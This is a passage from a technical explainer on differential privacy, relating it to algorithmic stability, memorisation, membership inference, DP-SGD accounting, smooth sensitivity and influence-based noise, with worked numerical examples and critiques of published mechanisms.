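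The waste is in the last step, which replaces a by 1. If a really were 1, there would be no room for b to exceed it. To do better, think of an attacker who guesses "S" whenever the model falls in E. This attacker has false-alarm rate a and detection rate b. Applying the privacy definition to the models outside E, with the datasets swapped, gives a second inequality, 1 − a ≤ e^ε·(1 − b) + δ. Rearranged, the two are

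b − a ≤ (e^ε − 1)·a + δ

b − a ≤ (e^ε − 1)·(1 − b) + δ.

Add them and collect the terms in b − a, and the result is

b − a ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that the (ε, δ) condition is equivalent to a lower limit on the trade-off curve, so the two inequalities are all that the condition requires of a test. Nobody can therefore improve the bound without knowing more about the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm returns a model with loss 1 in 73% of runs when the example is present and in 27% of runs when it is absent, and a model with loss 0 otherwise. The algorithm satisfies ε = 1, and including the example changes the average loss by 0.46, which is exactly the maximum the bound allows.

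### Reading the limit at different values of ε

An example's memorisation score is the difference between how often models label it correctly when trained with it and when trained without it. The models that label the example correctly form a set, so the same bound applies to the score. The values in the table are for δ close to 0.

| ε | Simple bound, e^ε − 1 | Sharper bound | Chance of a correct label with the example, if it is 1% without |
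|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.05 | at most 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.72 (empty) | 0.46 | at most 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.39 (empty) | 0.76 | at most 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,980 (empty) | 0.999 | at most 99.97% |

At ε = 0.1, no example can have a memorisation score above 0.05, so a reliably measured score of 0.2 would refute the privacy claim. At ε = 1, including an example in training cannot take the model from always wrong on that example to always right, but it could raise the chance of a correct prediction from 27% to 73%. At ε = 2, the chance could rise from 12% to 88%, which most people would call memorisation. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows almost any change, at least for labels.

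The uniform bound can be too pessimistic, as the last column shows, because it covers the worst case, which is an example that the model has a moderate chance of getting right anyway. When an outcome is very unlikely without the example, the factor e^ε gives a tighter limit. If a language model that hasn't seen a certain password would produce it with probability one in a million, then at ε = 8 a model trained on it produces it with probability at most 0.3% (plus δ). A large ε can therefore still give a useful limit for rare secrets, even though it gives none for a yes-or-no label.

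These limits require a bounded loss. A loss between 0 and B multiplies the limit by B, and an unbounded loss has no limit of this kind. The guarantee must also cover the type of change being made. If ε = 1 holds only for removing an example, ε doubles for replacing one, and the limit rises from 0.46 to 0.76. Ten copies of a document count as ten examples, so if ε = 0.1 for one copy, the guarantee for removing all ten is only ε = 1.

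Less obviously, the limit applies only to averages over the algorithm's randomness. Suppose an algorithm tosses a fair coin, turns it over if a certain record is in the data, and publishes the result. The output is heads half the time with or without the record, so the algorithm is perfectly private, with ε = 0. Yet for any fixed toss, adding the record changes the output. The influence scores of Ilyas and Engstrom hold the random choices of one training run fixed, so they can be large even for a model with a very small ε.

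The size of δ matters more for privacy than for stability. Wang and colleagues consider an algorithm that picks √n of the n examples at random and trains on those without any noise. With 10,000 examples it uses 100, so each example has a 1% chance of affecting the model, and the algorithm satisfies ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. By the formula above, its stability constant is 0.01, as good as for an algorithm with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0. But it protects privacy much less, because it may expose 100 people completely. This is why privacy guarantees usually require a δ well below 1/n, even though an algorithm with a larger δ can still be stable.

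### Stable but not private

The implication does not run the other way. Consider a ridge regression with one feature and up to 10,000 examples, where all inputs and labels lie between 0 and 1. Training minimises

½ Σ (y − θx)² + 5,000θ².

The best slope is Σxy/(Σx² + 10,000), which lies between 0 and ½. By the leverage formula, removing an example changes the slope by x(y − θx) divided by the remaining curvature. The numerator is at most 1 and the remaining curvature is at least 10,000, so the slope moves by at most 0.0001. The loss ½(y − θx)² at any test point also moves by at most 0.0001, so the algorithm is very stable.

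Publishing the exact slope, like publishing the exact average, lets an attacker who knows all the other records tell whether the target was included, unless removing the target leaves the slope unchanged. The published value has probability 1 in one case and probability 0 in the other, so only δ = 1 would satisfy the definition's inequality. Wang and colleagues note that any deterministic algorithm that responds to its data at all can be stable but cannot be differentially private.

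Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, explain that uniform stability restricts only the average loss, not the probability of every event. To get differential privacy, they bound how far the parameters can move and add noise in proportion to that bound. In the example, adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.0001 to the slope gives μ = 1 for removals and hardly affects the predictions.

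They applied the same idea to predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin from patients' records. Earlier work with a different private method had found the models unacceptably inaccurate even at ε = 5. Adding noise to a regularised regression gave accurate models at ε = 0.3 with privately tuned settings, and at ε = 0.1 with settings chosen independently of the data. But the better models also made it easier to infer a patient's genetic markers from the dose and some background information. The privacy guarantee does not forbid this. It limits what a patient's own record adds to the model, and an accurate model of how genes affect dosage works on patients who were never in the data. (Wu and colleagues used worst-case noise; influence functions can suggest how much a particular dataset needs.)

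They bounded how far the parameters move, not how much the loss changes, and the difference matters. Suppose a dataset contains the same feature twice, so that a model predicts θ₁x + θ₂x and only the sum of the two parameters affects its predictions. An algorithm could return (0.3, 0) when a certain record is present and (0, 0.3) when it is absent. The loss is the same in both cases, so β is 0, and noise scaled to the change in loss would also be 0. Anyone who reads the parameters could then tell whether the record was present. In neural networks, too, many different lists of parameters give the same predictions, such as those that differ only in how the hidden units are numbered.

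Some tasks that a stable algorithm can learn cannot be learned under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), even by a noisier algorithm. A very simple example is finding a threshold between 0 and 1 that separates points labelled 0 on its left from points labelled 1 on its right, which is easy without privacy. Wang and colleagues, reworking a result of Chaudhuri and Hsu, consider more than e^{εn} tiny, separate intervals and one dataset for each, with all n points packed into that interval on both sides of a threshold. An accurate algorithm must return a threshold inside the right interval with probability of, say, 0.9. Turning one dataset into another takes at most n replacements, which can shrink a probability by at most a factor e^{εn}. So on the first dataset, the algorithm must give every other interval a probability of at least 0.9·e^{−εn}. There are at least e^{εn} other intervals, so their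 total probability is at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for the right interval when accuracy requires 0.9.

### The generalisation gap as an average of replacement effects

An exact identity connects the gap between test loss and training loss to the effects of individual examples.

Draw n training examples z₁, …, zₙ independently from the same distribution, plus one more example z′. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set with zᵢ replaced by z′. The expected test loss is the average of ℓ(A(S), z′), where the model has not seen z′. But a model trained on S⁽ⁱ⁾ has not seen zᵢ, and all the examples come from the same distribution, so ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) has the same average. Subtract the expected training loss, which is the average of ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) over i, and

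expected gap = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ ( ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) ) ].

Each term is the change in an example's own loss when another example replaces it. The gap is therefore the average self-influence, measured by replacement. Boudou and colleagues use this step to show that if replacing one example changes an algorithm's loss by at most β, its expected gap is at most β. If the example is removed instead of replaced, the identity holds with the test loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples rather than n, which rarely makes a noticeable difference.

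As a check, suppose the model is the average of 100 numbers drawn from a distribution with variance 0.09, and the loss is squared error. The expected training loss is 0.09 × (1 − 1/100) and the expected test loss is 0.09 × (1 + 1/100), so the gap is 0.0018. The influence function estimates the self-influence of a number x as 2(x − average)²/100, which averages about 0.00178 over the data. So the trained model and its influence estimates are enough to predict the gap to within about 1%, without any test data. For a neural network, all the errors in the influence estimates would carry over to the predicted gap.

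If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the own-loss effect averaged over training randomness is the memorisation score. A classifier with 100% accuracy on its training data and 95% on new data has an average memorisation score of about 0.05. The average would be the same whether every example had a score of 0.05 or one in twenty had a score of 1 and the rest 0.

### Overfitting and membership inference

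A model overfits when this gap is large. In *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, Yeom and colleagues analyzed how overfitting helps an attacker identify training examples. In their experiment, a coin flip decides whether the attacker gets an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same distribution. The attacker sees the example and the model, then guesses where the example came from. The attacker's advantage is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so 0 means the guesses are no better than chance and 1 means they are always right.

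They prove that an ε-private algorithm limits the advantage to e^ε − 1. Their proof compares models trained on neighbouring datasets, so the sharper bound also applies here and limits the advantage to at most 0.46 at ε = 1.

Overfitting is enough to make an attack possible. An attacker who guesses that an example was used in training whenever the model labels it correctly has a detection rate equal to the training accuracy and a false-alarm rate equal to the test accuracy. For the classifier with 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy, the attacker's advantage is the difference, 0.05. Yeom and colleagues ran a similarly simple attack on image classifiers and found that it did almost as well as a published attack that needs far more computation and background knowledge.

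A model that doesn't overfit can still leak its training data. The ridge regression above has an expected gap of at most about 0.0002, yet its exact slope reveals the target. Real attackers often see only predictions, but these can leak the data too if the training algorithm is malicious. Yeom and colleagues describe an algorithm designed to secretly help the attacker. It produces a model that is nearly as stable as one trained normally, but whose predictions reveal exactly who was in the data. When they built this into deep image classifiers, accuracy fell very little.

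A model that overfits little in the ordinary sense can also leak which examples it was trained on without anyone intending it. Engineers sometimes train a classifier to give the same answer when an image is altered slightly, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. An attacker can estimate an image's distance from the boundary, and a large distance suggests that the image was in the training set. On one benchmark, this attack was correct up to 90% of the time, far more often than the gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images would suggest.

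Stability does offer some protection against an attacker who computes a score for the example, such as its loss, and compares it with a threshold. If training on an example moves its score only slightly, the attacker's guess changes only for examples whose scores were already near the threshold. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) bounds this attacker's advantage by 2·Q·L·β, where β is the stability constant, L is the most that the score can change per unit of loss, and Q is an upper limit on how densely the scores are concentrated. The bound is weaker when Q is large, as in a network that fits its training data almost perfectly. Most losses are then close to zero, so a tiny shift can move many examples across a threshold.

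### Asking the same data many questions

The discussion so far assumes that the algorithm runs once. Analysts usually reuse the same data and choose each question based on earlier answers. In that setting, differential privacy gives a guarantee that ordinary stability does not.

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, study an analyst who asks k questions of the form "what is the average of this quantity in the population?" and wants every answer to be correct to within α. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the required number of examples is

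- log(k)/α² if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance
- k/α² if the analyst adapts the questions and receives exact averages over the data
- √k/α² if the analyst adapts the questions and receives private answers.

For 10,000 questions and α = 0.1, that is about 900, a million and 10,000.

Exact averages do this badly even though each one is very stable, since changing one example moves it by at most 1/n. Together, however, the answers reveal the sample. After roughly α²n random questions, an analyst can use the answers to construct a new question whose average in the sample differs from its population average by α. The same problem arises when a researcher tests hundreds of useless predictors, keeps those that happen to correlate with the outcome, and combines them into an index that seems to predict well on the same data.

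When the answers are private, the analyst's next question depends on the data only through outputs that no single example affects much, so that question cannot fit the sample too closely. Bassily and colleagues prove that if the whole sequence of answers is private with ε around α and a small enough δ, and the answers are close to the sample averages, then they are also close to the population averages. This privacy condition explains the √k in the required sample size. One example moves an average by 1/n, and normal noise of size α gives each answer a μ of 1/(nα). Over k answers, μ grows to √k/(nα). Setting that equal to α gives n = √k/α².

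### How DP-SGD enforces the limit

Nobody knows how far one example can move a neural network's final parameters, so noise can't be added at the end, as it was in the ridge regression. DP-SGD instead limits each example's effect at every step of training. One step works as follows.

1. Put each training example in the batch with a small probability p, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
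3. Clip the gradients: if one is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters as in ordinary training.

In the five-point regression from the previous section, the gradients of (1,2), (1,2), (2,3), (2,4) and (4,3) at θ = 0 are −2, −2, −6, −8 and −12. Clipping with C = 4 changes them to −2, −2, −4, −4 and −4, so removing (4,3) changes the sum by 4 instead of 12. With σ = 1, the noise also has standard deviation 4, so this step has μ = 1 if all five points are in the batch. Clipping also distorts the total gradient, which becomes −16 instead of −30, and it shrinks the largest gradients the most.

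What remains is to add up the privacy loss over all the steps. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that trade-off curves allow a tight analysis of DP-SGD. Take a sampling rate of p = 0.01, T = 1,000 steps and σ = 1, and consider an attacker who sees every noisy sum. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, and along the direction of the target's gradient, each sum contributes a draw x that has mean 0 if the target is not in the data. If the target is in the data, the mean is 1/σ in the 1% of steps that use it. The ratio of the probabilities of x in the two cases is

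1 + p·(e^{x/σ − 1/(2σ²)} − 1).

In the absence of the target, this ratio has mean 1 and variance p²(e^{1/σ²} − 1), so a single step provides very little evidence. The attacker adds up the logarithms of the ratios. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal, and its variance here is about

μ² = T·p²·(e^{1/σ²} − 1).

The letter μ is justified. Dong and colleagues proved that the trade-off curves of many nearly private steps combine into a Gaussian curve, and *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) describes that curve as the difficulty of telling a normal distribution with mean −μ²/2 from one with mean μ²/2, both with variance μ². The sum of logarithms has just these means and this variance. With the numbers above,

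μ = 0.01 × √(1,000 × 1.718) ≈ 0.41.

An attacker who accepts 5% false alarms therefore detects the target about 11% of the time. The attacker's advantage is at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, or 0.16. The same limit applies to the memorisation score and to the removal effect for a loss between 0 and 1. The matching (ε, δ) pair alone, with ε about 1.6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, would give a looser limit of 0.67.

Much of the protection comes from the random batches. The target is in about 10 of the 1,000 batches, and if an attacker knew which ones, μ would be √10, or 3.2, instead of 0.41. The 0.41 figure therefore holds only if training really draws its batches at random and keeps the draws secret. The value of μ is also very sensitive to the noise multiplier σ, because σ appears in an exponent in the formula. Halving σ to 0.5 raises μ to 2.3.

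The central-limit figure is an approximation, and I would not call it a guarantee.

A few steps provide much more evidence than the rest because the batch includes the target and the noise happens not to cover it. These steps give the true sum a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on that tail. Published privacy claims should therefore come from a numerical accountant, a program that tracks the privacy loss over all the steps without assuming a normal sum.

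Even a correct ε is only an upper limit, and two models with the same ε can leak different amounts. Sebag and colleagues trained two kinds of image generators with DP-SGD and the same privacy budget. In a generative adversarial network, only one of the two component networks, the discriminator, sees real images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from the real images themselves, and its training loss gives heavy weight to images with little noise, which amplifies small changes in the parameters. Membership inference worked consistently better against the diffusion models. (The privacy loss of a particular example can also be far below the limit, and there are ways to calculate it.)

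More noise does not always reduce the effect of an example. Boudou and colleagues studied training spread over several participants, some of them malicious, with a server that filters out suspicious updates. The malicious participants test whether one example is in the training data, and send harmful updates only if the test is positive. Noise in the honest updates makes the harmful ones harder to filter out. Adding noise therefore makes training less stable until the noise is strong enough to make the test fail, and then stability improves. In experiments with seven participants, one of them malicious, the generalisation gap of logistic regressions first rose with the noise and then fell. They add that the privacy budgets used in practice typically lie in the range where the gap still rises.

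## Setting privacy noise from influence functions

For a simple estimate, such as a median or a regression slope, we can often work out how far one example can move it. We can then compute the estimate once and add noise to the result, ideally just enough to hide any one example, instead of adding noise at every training step as DP-SGD does. The amount of noise can itself reveal information about an example if we set it from the influence function, which seems a natural guide but whose value depends on the data.

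### Global, local and smooth sensitivity

The sensitivity of an estimate is the largest change that replacing one record can cause. The original method of Dwork and colleagues sets the noise from the global sensitivity, the largest such change over all possible datasets. The global sensitivity of the average of 100 numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.01. Dwork and Lei (2009) point out in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* that it is infinite if the numbers have no upper limit, because a single extreme value can move the average arbitrarily far.

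Extreme values usually have little effect on the median, but its global sensitivity can still be huge. For example, a dataset of 101 incomes, each between 0 and 1,000,000, might contain 51 zeros and 50 incomes of 1,000,000. The median, the 51st smallest, is zero. Changing one of the zeros to 1,000,000 makes the median 1,000,000. The global sensitivity is therefore the whole range, even though one person hardly moves the median of most real income data.

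Setting the noise from the local sensitivity, which is the largest change that replacing one record in the actual dataset can cause, can reveal information about one person. Suppose 52 of the incomes are zero. No single replacement can move the median, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the server publishes an exact zero. If one of those 52 people had earned a million, the local sensitivity would have been 1,000,000 and the server would have added enormous noise. Anyone who sees the output can therefore tell apart two datasets that differ in only one record.

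Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a 2007 paper, solve this problem by making the noise level change slowly from one dataset to the next. The smooth sensitivity of a dataset D is

SS(D) = max over D′ of e^{−ξ·d(D, D′)} · LS(D′),

where LS is the local sensitivity and d counts the records in which D and D′ differ. Every possible dataset contributes its local sensitivity, discounted by a factor e^{−ξ} for each record that separates it from D. Replacing one record changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes the smooth sensitivity by at most a factor e^ξ.

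For an estimate with p coordinates, adding normal noise with standard deviation 5√(2 log(2/δ))·SS/ε gives (ε, δ) differential privacy if ξ = ε/(4(p + 2 log(2/δ))). With p = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ξ is about 1/120, so local sensitivity is discounted by less than 1% per replacement. The method therefore needs a large dataset to keep the noise small, even when the data are well behaved. If all 101 incomes are zero, the nearest dataset with a local sensitivity of a million is 50 replacements away, and the smooth sensitivity is still about 660,000. With 10,001 zeros, that dataset is 5,000 replacements away, and the smooth sensitivity falls to about 10⁻¹².

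Dwork and Lei took another route, called propose-test-release:

1. Propose a limit on the local sensitivity without looking at the data.
2. Count how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded the limit, and add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count. One record changes the count by at most 1, so the noisy count is private.
3. If the noisy count is above log(1/δ)/ε, release the estimate with noise scaled to the proposed limit. Otherwise, refuse to answer.

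With ε = 1 for the test and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14 records. The 10,001 zeros pass easily, and the test almost always refuses the dataset with 52 zeros. The drawbacks are that the test uses some of the privacy budget and that some datasets get no answer.

### How influence limits private accuracy

The gross-error sensitivity γ is the largest size of the influence function over all possible examples. Slavkovic and Molinari (2021), in *Perturbed M-Estimation*, note that it closely resembles the local sensitivity, since both take the worst case over observations from a fixed starting point. One record makes up 1/n of the data, so adding the worst possible record moves the estimate by about γ/n, and replacing one record moves it by up to about 2γ/n.

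In *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012) proved that a large γ makes private estimates inaccurate for any algorithm. Their proof starts from a distribution F and mixes in a small share of the worst possible point to get a second distribution, G. This typically changes only about log 2/(2ε) records in a sample of n, or four at ε = 0.1. A private algorithm behaves similarly on datasets that differ in so few records, so it cannot be accurate for both F and G if the right answers are far apart. At ε = 0.1, the average error for at least one of the two distributions is at least γ/(4n). Here γ is measured for the finite share 4/n rather than an infinitesimal one.

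For the average of 10,000 incomes between 0 and 1,000,000, γ is at least 500,000, and the error is at least 12.5. The theorem has to involve two distributions because an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the right answer for F is perfectly private, and it is also perfectly accurate if F is the true distribution.

A small γ does not guarantee a small error under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. Suppose the data are spread evenly over an interval of width 2, and we know only that its centre lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. The sample median is never off by more than 1. But with 100 records and ε = 0.1, Chaudhuri and Hsu's bound implies that every private algorithm has an average error of more than 22 for some position of the centre. This follows from the counting argument that ruled out private thresholds in the previous section, applied to possible positions of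 the centre instead of intervals. This part of the error shrinks exponentially as n grows.

When δ is above zero, it is enough for the range and γ both to be bounded. Chaudhuri and Hsu analyse adding noise scaled to the estimate's smooth sensitivity, assuming that γ stays bounded for every distribution close to the true one. They find that privacy adds an error of order γ/(εn), plus a term that grows with the range but shrinks exponentially in √n. Smooth sensitivity is hard to compute in general, because it is a maximum over all datasets.

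They also give an efficient alternative for estimates that solve an equation. The algorithm picks its answer at random, and a candidate's probability falls exponentially with its error in solving the equation on the data. The number of records needed grows in proportion to γ but only logarithmically with the range.

### Avella-Medina's mechanism

Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference*, replaced the smooth sensitivity with a quantity that is easy to compute. He releases

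T + γ · 5√(2 log(n) · log(2/δ))/(εn) · Z,

where T is the estimate, Z is a standard normal draw for each coordinate, and γ is the empirical gross-error sensitivity. This γ is the largest influence that any possible example could have on the dataset at hand, whether or not the dataset contains such an example. The formula is that of Nissim and colleagues with √(log n)·γ/n in place of the smooth sensitivity.

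It applies to M-estimators, which are solutions θ of an equation Σψ(xᵢ, θ) = 0. Least squares and maximum likelihood have this form, with ψ as the gradient of an example's loss. The influence of x is ψ(x, θ)/M, where M is the negative of the average slope of ψ. So γ is finite if ψ is bounded and M is not zero.

Huber's estimate of the centre of a set of numbers is a standard example. It is the value θ for which the differences between the numbers and θ, each clipped to lie between −c and c, add up to zero. If the scale of the data is known to be 1, the usual cut-off is c = 1.345. Each observation within the cut-off contributes a slope of 1 to M and the rest contribute 0, so M is the share of the data within 1.345 of the estimate. For normal data that share is 0.82, and γ = 1.345/0.82 = 1.64.

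The noise for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ is then as follows. The sampling error is the standard deviation the estimate would have without privacy noise.

| n | Privacy noise | Sampling error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.032 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0032 | 0.0036 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00016 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The noise equals the sampling error at about 18,000 observations. At a million, the noise raises the total error by just over 1%, because it shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks only as fast as 1/√n.

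Lowering the cut-off c would reduce the noise only to a limited extent, because Huber's estimate approaches the median as c goes to zero, and the median's γ on the same data is still 1.25. Raising c to 3 almost doubles γ. Slavkovic and Molinari use such a cut-off to trade off statistical efficiency against privacy noise, in a method that adds the noise to the loss function before minimising it.

A simpler method can add less noise when we know roughly where the data lie. If we clip all observations to within R of a known value and publish their average, the global sensitivity is 2R/n. By the exact calculation for normal noise, the standard deviation must be 4.2 times the sensitivity at these privacy settings. For n = 10,000, that is 0.0084 if R = 10 and 0.84 if R = 1,000. Avella-Medina's mechanism adds less noise only when R is above about 16. Much of its disadvantage comes from the multiplier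 5√(2 log(2/δ)), which is about 27 here. Other noise distributions may suit a data-dependent scale better than the normal, such as Hladík and Tětek's PolyPlace, which has Laplace noise as a limiting case.

Avella-Medina uses the same formula to release private p-values, with the influence function of the p-value itself. Private p-values need far more data. If the Huber estimate lies two standard errors from zero, the p-value is 0.046, and at n = 10,000 the formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. Even with a million observations, the standard deviation is 0.017.

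### Checking that the guarantee applies

The formula returns a noise level for any dataset, but the privacy theorem holds only under three conditions. Both ψ and its slope must be bounded. M must stay above some positive number b for every dataset the server might hold, not just the current one. M must also change smoothly when the data or the parameters change a little.

Huber's estimate can violate the condition on M. If half the observations lie at 0 and half at 10, any value between 1.345 and 8.655 solves the equation, so there may be no observations within the cut-off, and M is then zero. A privacy guarantee covers every dataset the rules allow, so the rules must exclude such datasets, even if real data may never look like that. Avella-Medina mentions the option of returning "No Reply" when a condition fails. The decision to refuse must then also be private, as in propose-test-release,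 because a refusal could otherwise leak information about a record.

Suppose the server can guarantee b = 0.1, so that at least a tenth of the data always lies within the cut-off. One part of the theorem's minimum sample size is then

(1 + 120 · log(0.82/0.1))² / (14.5·C²) ≈ 4,400/C².

A second requirement is that n be at least 5,800·C′², before adding the terms for smoothness. If C and C′, which are constants from the proof, were both 1, a sample of 10,000 would narrowly meet these two requirements and a million would meet them comfortably. But whether a sample is large enough depends on the actual constants, and the first requirement grows roughly like 1/ε². Computing a noise level of 0.013 therefore doesn't yet show that adding that much noise ensures privacy.

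The proof also does not fully cover moderate sample sizes. Its lemmas bound the smooth sensitivity by about 4γ/n for large n, but the mechanism uses √(log n)·γ/n. The square root is 3.0 at n = 10,000 and 3.7 at a million, and it reaches 4 only at about nine million. For well-behaved data the local sensitivity is close to 2γ/n, so the mechanism probably adds enough noise for such data, but the lemmas do not prove it. Replacing √(log n) with 4 would close most of this gap and raise the noise at n = 10,000 only from 0.013 to 0.018.

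The other gap is that the proof does not check how quickly γ changes between neighbouring datasets. An upper bound on the smooth sensitivity is safe for setting noise only if the bound itself changes slowly. With 10,000 normal observations, about 8,200 lie within the cut-off. Replacing one observation typically moves only a few others across it, which changes γ by well under 0.1%, and ξ allows 0.8%. Heavily rounded data could behave worse, because thousands of identical values may lie exactly at the cut-off and cross it together. The smoothness condition is meant to exclude such jumps, and a version of Huber's function with rounded corners would satisfy it more easily.

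A safer design guarantees privacy even when the data are poorly conditioned. In linear regression, M corresponds to the matrix of the features' squares and cross-products, and its smallest eigenvalue corresponds to b. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (Aryanfard, Henzinger and Rostamkhani, 2026) revisits a method that estimates this eigenvalue privately and uses the result to choose a penalty on large parameters. The method requires known limits on the size of the inputs and labels. If the matrix is nearly singular, the method loses accuracy but keeps its privacy guarantee. The paper also gives a counterexample to the method's original accuracy bound and proves a corrected one.

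### Is privacy a weaker requirement than robustness?

Avella-Medina concludes that differential privacy is a weaker requirement than bounded influence. Adding noise can make an estimator with bounded influence private under his conditions, but a private estimator need not have bounded influence in the limit of large samples.

His counterexample lets the cut-off grow with n. For normal data it amounts to Huber's estimate with a cut-off such as c = n^{1/4}, which is 10 for 10,000 observations and 32 for a million. The noise is proportional to c/n, so it shrinks faster than the sampling error and eventually becomes negligible next to it. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, however, the noise is still slightly larger than the sampling error at a hundred million observations. If 1% of the data is replaced with extreme values on one side, the estimate shifts by 0.10 when n is 10,000 and by 0.32 when n is a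 million, and the shift keeps growing with n. With the fixed cut-off of 1.345, the shift stays near 0.017.

So the claim is correct, but it concerns a sequence of estimators. For any particular n, the cut-off is fixed and the influence is bounded. Avella-Medina's version of Chaudhuri and Hsu's lower bound shows that private estimates stop being informative if the influence grows faster than εn. Robust statistics has a stricter requirement, that the influence not grow with n at all.

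The difference comes from the number of records involved. Privacy concerns one record or a small group, while robustness concerns a fixed share of the data. In a dataset of a million records, a 1% share is 10,000 records. A privacy guarantee of ε = 1 for one record becomes ε = 10,000 for a group of that size, which is too weak to be useful.

A private algorithm can still be robust to a larger group if it is reliable enough on clean data. Suppose an algorithm with pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1 gives a badly wrong answer on clean data with probability one in a million. If someone corrupts 100 records, that probability can rise by at most a factor of e¹⁰, to about 2%. The algorithm has to be more reliable on clean data when the privacy is weaker or the group is larger.

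Later work has also strengthened the connection in the opposite direction. Northeastern University's *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* credits Dwork and Lei with observing that private algorithms are robust and with developing a general method for making robust algorithms private, but notes that all such methods led to larger errors than necessary. It presents the first conversion that works for any algorithm robust to adversarial corruption and yields pure differential privacy. The conversion requires robustness to deliberate changes to multiple records, which a bounded derivative does not guarantee.

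### Adding noise only for influential examples

Avella-Medina's mechanism adds the same amount of noise regardless of the data, enough to hide the most influential possible example. Most examples have much less influence than that, so adding noise only where the influence is large might preserve accuracy. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method in *Differentially Private ERM Based on Data Perturbation*. They first train a model without noise and use the influence function to estimate each example's effect on the parameters. They then continue training from that model, adding noise to an example's features only if removing the example would change the parameters by a factor outside the range e^{−ε} to e^ε.

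They argue that the examples they leave unaltered automatically have differential privacy. But the e^ε in the definition limits a ratio of probabilities, not a ratio of parameter values. In the earlier example of 100 numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.3, removing any one number changes the average by less than 3%. This is well inside the allowed range even at ε = 0.1, so the method would add no noise. The method also returns a "private" copy of the dataset that includes unaltered examples in their original form, so in this case it would publish all 100 numbers.

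Even if we fix the test and stop publishing the examples, the choice of which examples get noise can still leak information, because an example's influence depends on the other examples. In the five-point regression used earlier, the estimated influence of (2,4) on the slope has size 0.133. If (4,3) is missing, the curvature falls from 30 to 14 and the influence of (2,4) rises to 0.204. With a threshold of 0.15, (2,4) gets noise only if (4,3) is absent, so anyone who can tell whether (2,4) got noise learns whether (4,3) was in the data. Noise scaled to the local sensitivity leaks information in the same way.

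Kang and colleagues report better accuracy than with uniform noise on most of their datasets, particularly at larger values of ε. One would expect adding less noise to improve accuracy, so this result is not evidence that the privacy guarantee still holds. Their proof sketch treats the selection of examples as if it were fixed in advance, and it does not account for starting from a model trained without noise.

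Justifying noise that varies with influence requires a bound on how much the output probabilities of the whole procedure can differ between any two neighbouring datasets. The procedure includes the initial model, the influence estimates, the choice of examples and anything else it releases. One could make the noise level a smooth function of the data, as Nissim and colleagues do, or test privately whether a low level is safe, as Dwork and Lei do. One could also keep the noise uniform and calculate afterwards how much privacy each example lost. That analysis is valid, but it does not justify removing the noise.

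## Calculating the privacy loss of each example

A differential privacy guarantee has to cover the most exposed example in the worst possible dataset. Most examples have a much smaller privacy loss, which whoever holds the data can calculate. The calculation describes in more detail how well the noise protects each example, without changing the noise, which is the same for all of them.

### One dataset and one example

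*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) applies the (ε, δ) inequality to one pair: a fixed dataset and a fixed example z to add or remove. An algorithm that satisfies the inequality has (ε, δ) per-instance differential privacy for that pair. Taking the largest loss over all pairs recovers the ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee. As before, the attacker knows every other record.

Suppose the algorithm computes parameters θ̂ and publishes them after adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to each one. Write θ̂₋ for the parameters computed without z. The attacker then has to tell apart two normal distributions with the same spread, one centred on θ̂ and the other on θ̂₋. The trade-off curve for this pair is therefore exactly Gaussian, with

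μ = ‖θ̂₋ − θ̂‖/σ.

To find an example's privacy loss, we need the distance that the parameters move when it is removed.

### The exact change in the parameters

The influence function uses a derivative to estimate this distance. Wang gives an exact formula for smooth losses, which takes a few lines to derive.

Let J₋ be the training objective without z. Its gradient is zero at θ̂₋. At θ̂ the gradient of the full objective is zero, so the gradient of J₋ there must be −∇ℓ(z, θ̂). Moving in a straight line from θ̂ to θ̂₋ therefore changes the gradient of J₋ by +∇ℓ(z, θ̂). A change in gradient along a line equals the average Hessian on that line times the distance travelled, so

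θ̂₋ − θ̂ = H̄₋⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂),

where H̄₋ is the Hessian of J₋ averaged over the line. The Newton step replaces this average with the curvature of J₋ at θ̂, and the influence function also leaves the removed example's curvature in.

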